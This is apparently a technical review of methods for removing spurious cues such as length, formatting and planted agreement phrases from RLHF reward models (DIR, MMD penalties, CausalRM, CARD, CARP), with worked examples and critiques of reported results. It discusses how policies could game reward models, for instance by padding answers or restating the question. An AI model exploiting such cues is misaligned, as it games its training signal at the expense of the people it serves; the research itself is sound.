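$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}(H;b) = \mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}\big[\log p(b\mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(H)p(b)}\big[\log p(b\mid H)\big].$$

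The first average is over real pairings of representation and attribute, and the second is over shuffled ones. If $H$ contains no information about $b$, shuffling makes no difference and the bound is zero. The bound is never below the exact value, $\mathbb{E}[\log p(b\mid H)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(b)]$. Since $p(b)$ is the average of $p(b\mid H)$ over all representations, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts a number no larger than the one in the exact formula. The gap can be large. If $b$ is a fair coin flip and $H$ predicts it correctly 80% of the time, the true information is 0.19 nats and CLUB gives 0.42.

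Nobody knows $p(b\mid H)$, so a small classifier $q$ estimates it. On a batch of $B$ pairs the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid H_i)\Big].$$

(Li and colleagues print this loss with a minus sign in front, which would push the information up. It is presumably a slip, since the original CLUB algorithm has the sign right.)

On each batch, the classifier first takes a few training steps to improve its prediction of $b$ from the current representations. The reward model then takes one step to reduce the ranking loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. This step changes the representations, so the classifier has to train again on the next batch. The whole procedure took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model.

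### Non-linear dependence and attributes of pairs

Earlier methods penalised the Pearson correlation between score and length, which measures only how well a straight line fits. Suppose answers of 100, 300 and 500 words are equally common, and a reward model adds a point to every 300-word answer regardless of content. The correlation between length and the added point is zero, because the short and long answers cancel. But length determines whether the point is added, so the mutual information between them is 0.92 bits. A policy trained on this score would drift towards 300 words, and a penalty on correlation would not prevent it.

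Li and colleagues found the exact length of an answer too hard to predict from a compressed representation, so they record only whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. Taking differences within a pair also removes any constant added to all the scores for one prompt. The ranking loss ignores such constants, so if a penalty compares single answers across prompts, the network can partly satisfy it by lowering all scores on prompts that call for long answers, while still favouring the longer answer to each prompt.

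This simplification loses some of the benefit of using mutual information. In the 300-word example, the extra point favours the longer answer when the pair is 100 and 300 words long, and the shorter answer when it is 300 and 500. If the labels are unrelated to length, knowing which answer is longer then gives no information about the difference in scores, so DIR would miss the bias. The method also allows a finer attribute, such as the length band of each answer, which would catch it.

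### Marginal and conditional independence

An older line of work starts from what should happen if somebody changed only the bias. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been with the attribute set to $z$ and everything else unchanged. Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this directly. What they derive instead is a statistical pattern that any invariant predictor must show, and the pattern depends on how the data arose.

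If people judge a text after reading it, and a hidden common cause links $Z$ to their judgement, an invariant predictor must satisfy marginal independence, $f(X) \perp Z$, which means its scores have the same distribution at every value of $Z$. If the label came first and somebody wrote the text to fit it, the predictor must satisfy conditional independence, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, so these distributions need only match among texts with the same label. The conditional form also applies when people judge the text but the link between $Z$ and their judgement comes from data selection, provided that the link is purely spurious.

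The choice between the conditional and marginal penalties matters in practice. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that they carried a spurious signal about the star rating, then swapped the signal and counted how often the prediction changed. The rating caused the text in this data, so the conditional penalty was the right one, and it reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The best marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% and lowered accuracy considerably. On unaltered reviews of the same causal type, the model trained with the marginal penalty was more sensitive to swapped adjectives than the model trained with no penalty.

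Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, brought both penalties to reward models. They sort answers into bins by the named attribute and compare the bins' score distributions by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\big)^2,$$

which looks through a class of functions $\mathcal F$ for the one whose average differs most between $P$ and $Q$. With a rich enough class it is zero only when the distributions match. Their unconditional model adds the discrepancies between all pairs of bins to the ranking loss. The conditional model does this separately for chosen and for rejected answers.

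To test sycophancy, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected answer otherwise. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93% of test prompts, compared with 63% under the unconditional penalty and 20% under the conditional one. The theory predicts the conditional penalty's advantage here, because the researchers attached the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred. The user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the test measures attachment to a phrase more than willingness to endorse errors. The unconditional penalty did better on two other tests. On film reviews, it raised accuracy from about 74% to 88%, while the conditional penalty lowered it to about 59%. On a test of demographic discrimination, where lower scores are better,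 the average score was 0.058 with the unconditional penalty, 0.084 with the conditional one and 0.121 for the ordinary model.

Wang and colleagues' method matches bins of the bias, and its conditional version leaves the gap between chosen and rejected answers alone. Li and colleagues wrongly describe the method as matching the scores of chosen and rejected answers, and object that this would flatten the difference a reward model has to learn. Their objection partly applies to the unconditional version, as the two-cue example shows.

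Suppose the labels in that example are correct. With each pair in random order, a reward model that gets every label right picks the longer answer 80% of the time, so its choices have 0.28 bits of mutual information with length. Marginal independence would require it to pick the longer answer in exactly half the pairs, which would limit its accuracy to at most 70%. Even a model that judges only quality picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs, so it also violates marginal independence.

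Read literally, DIR's objective has the same defect, since it penalises any information that the predicted preference carries about length. The implementation largely avoids this because Li and colleagues always put the chosen answer first, both in the attribute ("is the chosen answer longer?") and in the representation, which is the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected answer's. The correct label is then the same for every pair, so it carries no information about length. The penalty can act only on differences between pairs whose winner is longer and pairs whose winner is shorter, which makes the requirement conditional on the correct label.

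| The score depends on | Accuracy | Bits shared with length, random order | Bits shared with length, winner first |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct label | 100% | 0.28 | 0 |
| the quality reading | 75% | 0.07 | 0 |
| length | 80% | 1 | 0.72 |
| both cues | 80% | 1 | 0.72 |

With the winner listed first, using length as well as quality lowers the ranking loss by 0.15 nats but adds 0.50 nats of information. Using quality alone is therefore best once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.3. No setting of an information bottleneck gives this result, which seems to me the strongest argument for naming the bias.

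The conditional requirement assumes the labels are sound, so if the labellers favoured length for its own sake, a model that reproduced their choices perfectly would incur no penalty. The penalty also weakens as the bias gets stronger. If the longer answer won 99.3% of pairs, as it would in *JudgmentBench* with labels that follow the intended quality, then whether the chosen answer is longer would hardly vary and would hold only 0.04 nats of information. Relying on length could reduce the ranking loss by up to 0.65 nats, so $\lambda$ would have to be around 15 to discourage it.

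DIR can also do harm when longer responses really are better. If longer winners tend to win by more because they contain more useful detail, DIR pushes the model to shrink those margins. The rankings can stay the same, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score. Veitch and colleagues concede a related point about their own theory, which assumes that the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ is statistically independent of it. When the two share a common cause, as detail and length might if both reflect a capable writer's effort, their penalties remove more information than necessary.

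### When the predictor is imperfect

Li and colleagues state the CLUB bound for any classifier $q$. Cheng and colleagues prove it only for the true probability $p(b\mid H)$, and say that with a learned approximation the formula "no longer guarantees" an upper bound. A simple counterexample is a classifier that ignores $H$ and always outputs the base rate of $b$. Shuffling the pairs of $H$ and $b$ then changes nothing, so the estimate is zero however much $H$ reveals about $b$.

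They do prove a weaker but still useful result. If the classifier's average KL divergence from the true probability is at most $\varepsilon$, the true information is always less than the estimate plus $\varepsilon$. A small penalty at the end of training therefore shows that little information remains only if $\varepsilon$ is also small, and computing $\varepsilon$ requires the true probability, which the classifier only approximates.

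Training adds a complication, because the reward model gains whenever the classifier fails. It can lower the penalty by discarding the information or by encoding it in a form that the classifier hasn't yet learned to read. DIR has some protection here. The score usually comes from a single linear layer on the representation, whereas the classifier has two layers and a learning rate 500 times the reward model's. If the score difference itself depends on which answer is longer, a well-trained classifier of that kind should be able to find out. (*CausalRM* uses an adversary as well, to keep reward information out of a separate non-causal part of the representation, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes.)

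After training, a developer can get a more reliable check than the running estimate by freezing the reward model, fitting a fresh classifier to predict $b$ from the score difference on held-out pairs, and testing whether it beats the base rate. Failure to beat it would be a good result, but only for answers like those in the test and for biases on the developer's list.

### What the experiments found

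To test length bias, Li and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork's comparisons. The chosen answers in these comparisons are shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet an ordinary reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. The reduction is modest and is measured with the linear measure that the paper criticises, though some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate.

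The researchers then trained policies by reinforcement learning against each reward model. One comparison method, PoE, has a separate output that captures length. Another, ALBM, penalises linear correlation, and a third subtracts 0.001 points per token. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, with TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, shown separately.

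| Reward model | Average of nine | TriviaQA | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 62.8 | 32.6 | 66.6 |
| Skywork's published model | 63.3 | 49.0 | 65.1 |
| PoE | 63.1 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| length penalty | 61.4 | 47.2 | 63.1 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 52.1 | 65.4 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 30.6 | 66.8 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 55.9 | 67.5 |

DIR ranks first in every column, but about three quarters of its gain over the starting model comes from TriviaQA. Its score on that factual recall benchmark rose 23 points after training on general prompts, probably because the model's phrasing changed rather than its factual knowledge. On the other eight benchmarks, DIR leads InfoRM by 0.7 points.

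Comparisons of whole answers favour DIR more clearly. Its policy beat the starting model in 54.3% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, with answers averaging 679 tokens against 754. The instructions to the judge, a large Qwen model, list conciseness among the criteria, so shorter answers had an advantage. On AlpacaEval, which corrects the win rate for length, DIR scored 19.7% and the next best method 13.2%. Li and colleagues also added the penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a policy with no earlier preference training, the nine-benchmark average rose from 53.3 to 56.3. (The paper prints 60.1, which doesn't match the nine scores it lists.)

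In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a share $\gamma$ of the HelpSteer3 comparisons. They put it in the chosen answer with probability $\alpha$ and in the rejected answer otherwise. They measured accuracy on clean pairs and on adversarial pairs, where the phrase appears in the rejected answer. The table gives clean accuracy first, then adversarial accuracy, in per cent.

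| $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 86.0, 88.9 | 88.1, 90.3 | 87.4, 93.9 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4, 82.6 | 86.3, 87.2 | 87.4, 88.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3, 90.7 | 89.5, 91.9 | 88.0, 92.2 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4, 79.7 | 86.4, 84.0 | 87.2, 86.2 |

Across all nine settings, adversarial accuracy averages 85.7% for the ordinary model, 88.3% for InfoRM and 90.0% for DIR. InfoRM achieves more than half of DIR's improvement without using any information about the phrase, which counts against the claim that a bias must be named.

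High adversarial accuracy is also a doubtful measure of indifference to the phrase. When $\alpha$ is 30%, the phrase marks the worse answer in training, and a model that has learned to penalise it does better on the adversarial pairs. At $\gamma = 40\%$, DIR scores 6.5 points higher with the phrase than without it, so it may well be using the phrase. A model that ignored the phrase should score about the same with and without it. By that standard InfoRM does best, with an average gap of 1.7 points over the nine settings, against 3.0 for DIR and 3.5 for the ordinary model. Some of the difference is probably sampling noise, but the experiment doesn't show that DIR removed the cue more completely than InfoRM's compression did.

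The evidence on formatting is cleaner. Li and colleagues took 71,600 comparisons and added a small number of false ones, in which a response won only because it had bold text (0.7% of pairs) or a list (1.4%). An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold versions 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. A model trained with DIR preferred them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the false pairs worked equally well on this measure, though Li and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench by 4 to 8 points. It is hard to see why removing about 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, would lower accuracy so much.

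Penalising two biases at once helped with both, but less than penalising each alone. With $\gamma = 40\%$ and $\alpha = 70\%$, the sycophancy penalty raised adversarial accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding a length penalty lowered it to 84.4%.

The effect of a stronger penalty is clearest on RM-Bench. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy pairs, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased DIR's accuracy on Hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it on Easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9% and on Normal pairs from 73.6% to 71.3%. The stronger penalty therefore made the model less reliant on style without making it better at judging content. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped sharply, which is why Li and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$.

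Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, got almost the same trade-off without labelling which training answers were longer or more formatted. They estimated how giving more weight to each Skywork comparison would change a reward model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then retrained with weights chosen to improve performance on Hard pairs at the expense of Easy ones. Over five runs, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs and 1.5 on Normal pairs. Somebody still has to name the bias, because the weights depend on a benchmark whose makers chose to vary length and formatting.

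## Splitting causal from non-causal factors

Penalising specific biases doesn't address those that nobody has thought of. CausalRM, published in January 2026, doesn't need a list of biases. It splits an answer's representation into a causal vector and a non-causal one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM as an extension of InfoRM, whose bottleneck it keeps.

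### CausalRM's loss

In the paper's causal graph, a prompt and its answer contain causal factors $z^c$, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors $z^n$, such as length and style. In an ordinary reward model, both can affect the score. CausalRM removes the direct link from $z^n$ by withholding it from the linear layer that produces the score. But the score can still depend on length if length is encoded in $z^c$, so the loss has to train the model to encode causal and non-causal factors in the correct vectors.

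The language model first turns the prompt and answer into an embedding $h$. As in InfoRM, further layers turn $h$ into Gaussian distributions, from which the method draws $z^c$ (128 dimensions) and $z^n$ (512). Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\mathrm{KL}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}^{n}_{\mathrm{KL}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

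$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual ranking loss, and the two KL terms penalise the information in each vector. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared distance between $h$ and its reconstruction from both vectors. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the ranking loss of an extra linear layer, the adversary, which predicts the preferred answer from $z^n$. The table shows what each term should prevent and how removing it changes accuracy on mathematics. "Familiar" problems come from the same sources as the training data, and "unfamiliar" ones come from five other collections.

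| Term | What it should prevent | Change without it, familiar | Change without it, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on $z^c$ | a causal vector that stores everything | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| KL on $z^n$ | a non-causal vector that grows without limit | −6.1 | −4.0 |
| reconstruction | vectors that lose most of the answer | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| adversary | information about preference leaking into $z^n$ | −3.1 | −4.1 |

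Each batch updates the adversary's weights to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. A gradient reversal layer between $z^n$ and the adversary leaves the vector unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The update therefore changes the layers that produce $z^n$, and the language model beneath them, to raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. If this works perfectly, the adversary ends up at chance, with a loss of $\ln 2$. With these additions, training took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary reward model.

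### Where a predictive cue goes

The adversary strips $z^n$ of any information that predicts preference. Spurious cues such as length also predict preference, so the loss pushes them into the causal factors, although they belong in $z^n$.

In the two-cue example, length correctly predicts the preferred response in 80% of pairs. If $z^n$ encoded length, the adversary could lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.50 nats. Removing length from $z^n$ therefore lowers the total loss by $0.05 \times 0.19$, or about 0.01. Encoding length in $z^c$ lowers the preference loss by a further 0.15. The KL penalty is tiny and about the same for either vector, and the reconstruction term requires one of them to encode length. The objective therefore favours treating length as causal.

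The information left in $z^n$ doesn't predict the label. Keeping it out of the score may still be worthwhile, since real reward models overuse weak cues such as jargon. But the training objective, like InfoRM's, identifies causal factors by how well they predict the label.

### Results on mathematics and dialogue

The researchers trained reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a policy against each reward model. The policy's gold reward was the share of its final answers that matched the known solution, so no judge model was involved. GoalRM, one of the comparison methods, trains the representation to distinguish good answers from bad ones by their likely outcomes.

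| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, familiar | Pairs, unfamiliar | Policy's accuracy, familiar | Policy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM has the best averages, but the ordinary model ranks pairs more accurately on MATH, one of the two familiar collections (60.2% against 58.4%). CausalRM's policy beats GoalRM's by only 1.5 points on familiar problems and 1.1 on unfamiliar ones.

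InfoRM collapsed because the policy often stopped before writing its final answer in the required box, so the checker found nothing to mark. In a separate test that fits this explanation, the researchers changed only the boxed answer in a solution, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. CausalRM's score moved in the expected direction in about 86% of cases, the ordinary model's in about 64%, and InfoRM's in fewer than 30%. This is good evidence that CausalRM's score depends on the final answer, and it also means that a correct answer after faulty reasoning usually raises the score.

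For dialogue, the researchers trained on Anthropic's comparisons and used Qwen3-Max to judge the resulting policies. On familiar prompts, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the ordinary model's policy and lost 12.1%. Against GoalRM's policy, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%. Two other judge models also preferred the CausalRM policy. The size of its advantage is less certain, because the paper's bootstrap analysis doesn't match its table of win rates. In the table, the margin over the ordinary model averages 38 points across six benchmarks, but the bootstrap interval runs from 17 to 28.

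### Length and a planted phrase

For the length test, the researchers sorted correct mathematics solutions into bins by length and averaged each reward model's normalised scores within each bin. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM. Wang and colleagues' penalty and ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality, both use length labels but had higher standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12 respectively. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

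Using only correct solutions is sensible, because their scores should not differ much. However, the bins contain solutions to different problems, and harder problems need longer solutions. A reward model that gave lower scores to every answer to a hard problem would look biased against length in this test, even if length had no effect on its scores among answers to the same problem. The test would be more convincing if it varied the length of solutions to the same problem.

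For the sycophancy test, the researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and before 30% of each in the test data. Compared with the same methods trained on clean data, accuracy on familiar dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model, 8.9 for GoalRM, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. Like Wang and colleagues' version, this tests reliance on a planted phrase more than sycophancy.

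The phrase was a very strong cue. If the researchers decided independently for each answer whether to add it, then whenever only one answer in a training pair had it, that answer was the preferred one 16 times out of 17. The loss strongly favours putting such a cue in $z^c$, so CausalRM's small drop is surprising. Perhaps the reversed gradient, which also reaches the language model, removes an easily read cue from $h$ before either vector can record it. Consistent with this, removing the adversary lowers accuracy on the altered pairs from 70.6% to 67.3%. If so, the gradient could also remove easily read signs of quality.

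The paper also credits the split itself, because accuracy on these pairs is 66.8% with a single vector. That comparison is doubtful because the single-vector results are identical to InfoRM's on every benchmark, and InfoRM ran with a KL weight of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's. The two versions therefore seem to differ in the strength of the bottleneck as well as the number of vectors.

### Recovering the factors with a stand-in

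A better basis for the split would be a proof that training recovers the right factors. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) give two such proofs in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors $Z$ produce the text through some function $g$. In the first setting, the developer observes a stand-in $A$ for the bias, such as length or the presence of a phrase. Factors that are statistically independent of $A$ form $Z_C$, and the rest form $Z_S$. The goal is to learn a vector $\hat Z_C$ such that $\hat Z_C$ and $Z_C$ can each be computed from the other. A reward model trained on $\hat Z_C$ would be counterfactually invariant to the bias.

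The theorem requires $g$ to be invertible, so every factor must be recoverable from the text. Word count is recoverable, but whether the writer worked out the answer or guessed it may not be, since both can produce the same text.

The causal factors must also be independent of the stand-in. Suppose a researcher assigns writers a target length by coin flip and uses the target as $A$. Factual accuracy is then independent of $A$, provided that the writers are equally accurate at both lengths. The measured length of ordinary answers is a worse stand-in, because accurate answers may be longer. In the two-cue example, the answer that reads as better is also the longer one in 65% of pairs, so the method would assign quality to $Z_S$ and discard it.

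The remaining condition is that the probability of any event involving $Z_S$ must change for some change in $A$. If a phrase appears in 20% of answers under one value of $A$ and 80% under the other, and 75% of answers are correct under both, the condition is met. If 50% of answers are correct instead, the condition fails, because the event "the phrase appears exactly when the answer is correct" has probability one half under both values.

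Continuous factors, which the proof uses, are more of a problem. Suppose lengths follow a bell curve centred on 400 words under one value of $A$ and on 600 under the other, with equal spread. An answer is then equally likely to have between 450 and 550 words under both values, so the condition fails. Lyapunov's theorem on vector measures implies that an event like this exists whenever $A$ takes finitely many values and the factors are continuous. Ng and colleagues say that two values of $A$ are enough, but their condition as written can't hold in that case.

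Independence from the stand-in doesn't guarantee invariance to the bias. Suppose accuracy and relevance are independent standard Gaussian variables, and length is independent of both. If we treat accuracy and relevance as coordinates in a plane and rotate each point by an angle proportional to the answer's length, the rotated pair has the same distribution at every length. Together with length, it still determines the text, so it fits the data as well as the original pair does. But changing only an answer's length changes the rotated pair, and could change a score based on it.

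The CausalRM paper has a similar theorem, with different data sources (environments) in place of $A$. The theorem relies on the same condition and also assumes that the learned $z^c$ has the same distribution in every environment. The training loss does not enforce that assumption because it uses no environment labels.

### Recovering the factors from disagreement

The second setting has no stand-in, but several labellers rate the answers, and each relies on only some of the factors. Ng and colleagues prove that the factors common to all labellers can be recovered under the first five conditions below. The last two ensure that these factors are the causal ones.

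| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings are weighted sums of factors, plus noise | accuracy adds two points at any length | accuracy counts only in short answers |
| The distribution of ratings reveals its parameters | Gaussian noise around an average | a cap at 5 that hides the difference between 6 and 7 |
| The factors vary in enough ways | some long answers are vague and some short ones detailed | length is always exactly twice the detail |
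| Labellers' weights vary in enough ways | five labellers with distinct priorities and five factors | two labellers and five factors |
| Labellers who use the same factors have no fixed ratio between weights | the balance of accuracy and tone varies from person to person | everyone who uses accuracy and tone weights them equally |
| Every labeller uses every causal factor | all of them value accuracy and relevance | one never checks facts, so accuracy drops out |
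| No spurious factor is common to all | some like length and others like lists | all like length, so it counts as causal |

The last condition fails when all labellers share a bias. This is where a developer most needs help, because pooling their labels can't average the bias away. The method also requires a record of who gave each rating, and the proof limits the learned model to the true number of shared factors. Ng and colleagues report no experiments in this setting.

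### Tests of the stand-in method

Their practical method, CARD (causal reward disentanglement), uses a stand-in. A network encodes each text as $\hat Z_C$ and $\hat Z_S$, and training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T\mid \hat Z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z\mid A)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, A),$$

where $T$ is the text. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second matches the encoding to a learned distribution in which only $\hat Z_S$ responds directly to $A$. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence between $\hat Z_C$ and $A$, including non-linear dependence. A small reward model then trains on $\hat Z_C$ with the usual ranking loss. Preference labels play no part in the split, so CARD avoids CausalRM's habit of treating whatever predicts the label as causal.

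On artificial data with known factors and a binary stand-in, Ng and colleagues predicted $Z_C$ from $\hat Z_C$ and $\hat Z_C$ from $Z_C$. The average $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.83. That is a fairly close match, but an average over both directions doesn't show how much of the mismatch is lost causal information and how much is leaked spurious information.

The sycophancy experiment used questions in which the user suggests an answer. The training data linked "Yes, you are right." to correct answers, and the tests weakened that link by varying amounts. The concept bias experiment used shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, then changed these associations in testing. Accuracy at the least favourable setting was as follows:

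| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is clearly more robust, although 60% is still low for a choice between two labels. A reward model trained on $\hat Z_C$ and $\hat Z_S$ together reached 55% on concept bias, so most of the gain over 31% came with the new encoding rather than the split. The split did reduce a direct measure of reliance on the concept, from 0.42 to 0.15. These experiments used BERT and GPT-2, both small and old, and trained no policies.

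### Reconstructing the prompt's intent

A third approach rewards an answer's connection to its prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method called CARP. It measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt from each answer, rather than rewriting training answers as Srivastava and colleagues do.

In their causal graph, an answer reflects the intent of its prompt, $w$, and artefacts, $z$, which are independent of the prompt. They assume that the two simply add up in the answer's embedding, $f(w) + g(z)$. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an embedding by a few active features out of many, keeps the 192 strongest features of the answer, $u$. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's embedding $x$, and the method records the squared error

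$$e(x,y) = \lVert Lu + b - x\rVert^2.$$

A low error should mean that the answer addresses the prompt. The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. Answers to the same prompt share its intent but differ in their artefacts, which should therefore average out. An artefact will not average out if it depends on the prompt, as code formatting does.

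Lu and colleagues prove that with enough data the decoder's weights approach those of an ideal decoder that depends only on intent, apart from an error that arises when artefacts change which features are strongest. Their bound for a single new answer has another term, which grows with the size of the artefacts and doesn't shrink with more data. The proof therefore gives a weaker guarantee for the decoder's output on one heavily padded answer than for its weights.

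The test of the decoder used 300 preferred answers on helpfulness, mathematics and safety, which GPT-4o-mini rewrote to be longer in half the cases and more sycophantic in the other half. The original had the lower reconstruction error in 87.7% of pairs. This figure was 79.3% when the decoder's training data had only one answer per prompt, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so having several answers per prompt did help. However, every pair compared an original with a GPT-4o-mini rewrite, so the decoder may partly have been responding to traces of rewriting. Rewrites that added neither length nor sycophancy would have tested this.

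The same decoder picked the preferred answer over the rejected one 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds information that preference labels lack. The result also shows that the decoder doesn't detect answer quality. On mathematics, where the rejected answers are mostly wrong solutions, it picked the preferred answer 47% of the time.

### A wrong answer that restates the prompt

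The reconstruction error enters the reward model's training through the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+\kappa\,[e(x,y_w)-e(x,y_l)]\big).$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the resulting score is the ordinary score minus $\kappa e$. Lu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 64,000 for the larger of their two models.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains almost everything a decoder needs to reconstruct the question, while "Canberra" contains very little. If the ordinary score favours "Canberra" by 2 points, the wrong answer still scores higher overall once its reconstruction error is more than $2/64{,}000$, or about 0.00003, below that of "Canberra". This difference is probably small, because 7% of training pairs exceed a cutoff of 0.005.

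Training stops well short of that limit but moves the model in the same direction. If a labeller prefers "Canberra" and that answer's error is higher by 0.001, the added term is 64. The loss is then close to zero before the model has learned to prefer the right answer, so the model learns almost nothing from the comparison that would have corrected it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CARP may reward wrong answers that stay on topic, and they rely on preference labels to teach accuracy. At this value of $\kappa$, the regulariser appears to leave many of those labels with almost no effect.

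Refusals have a related problem because declining a harmful request doesn't do what the prompt asks, so Lu and colleagues drop the added term for pairs above the cutoff. Accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench as a whole and from 82.9% to 89.9% on its reasoning questions, so the method evidently doesn't prevent a reward model from learning to recognise correct reasoning. In a test with longer and shorter rewrites of the same answers, where 50% would mean no preference for either length, the ordinary model scored 24.6% and CARP 48.0%. The best-of-8 gains were more modest, with the length-corrected win rate rising from 48.3% to 49.9% and answers about 3% shorter. None of these tests used answers that restate the question but answer it incorrectly. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could easily learn to write such answers,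 because repeating a question takes no knowledge.

### What each method needs and what supports it

| | CausalRM | CARD | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | preference labels only | a stand-in for the bias, or ratings from identified labellers | several answers per prompt |
| Proved | recovery of the causal factors, under conditions that training doesn't enforce | recovery of factors independent of the stand-in, or common to all labellers, under strong conditions | the decoder's weights approach those of an artefact-free decoder |
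| Optimisation tested | reinforcement learning on mathematics and dialogue | none | best-of-8 |

CARD has the clearest reason to work when a developer can vary the bias at random, because the causal factors are then more likely to be independent of the stand-in. CausalRM has the best results for biases that nobody has named, although its loss doesn't explain those results. But its tests of length and the planted phrase used fixed answers, so they don't show whether a strongly optimised policy would rediscover either cue.

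## Whether causal attributes can be identified

A developer who names a bias for DIR or chooses a stand-in for CARD is deciding which attributes are spurious. Crome instead requires a list of the attributes that make an answer good. Comparisons alone cannot justify either choice of attributes, so the first dispute is about what could.

### Two rewards that fit the same comparisons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give a simple example. A robot arm has to learn to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows it a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. Let $c = 1$ for a large box and $s = 1$ for a red one, with 0 otherwise. The rewards

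$$r_1 = c \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_2 = s$$

both put the preferred box one point ahead in every comparison, so both have a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31 per pair. Given a large blue box and a small red one, $r_1$ picks the large box and $r_2$ picks the red one. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they would fit both rewards equally well.

Correlations in text are weaker than this, but the problem remains. In the two-cue example, the longer answer wins 80% of pairs and the answer that reads as better wins 75%. Two different situations could produce those figures. In the first, people care only about true quality, and writers who know the answer tend to write both more and better, so length and the quality reading are both noisy signs of true quality. In the second, people like length for its own sake, and choose the longer answer 92% of the time when it also reads as better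 and 57% when it reads as worse. If the longer answer reads as better in 65% of pairs, the comparisons have exactly the same distribution in both situations, so a reward model learns the same score from them.

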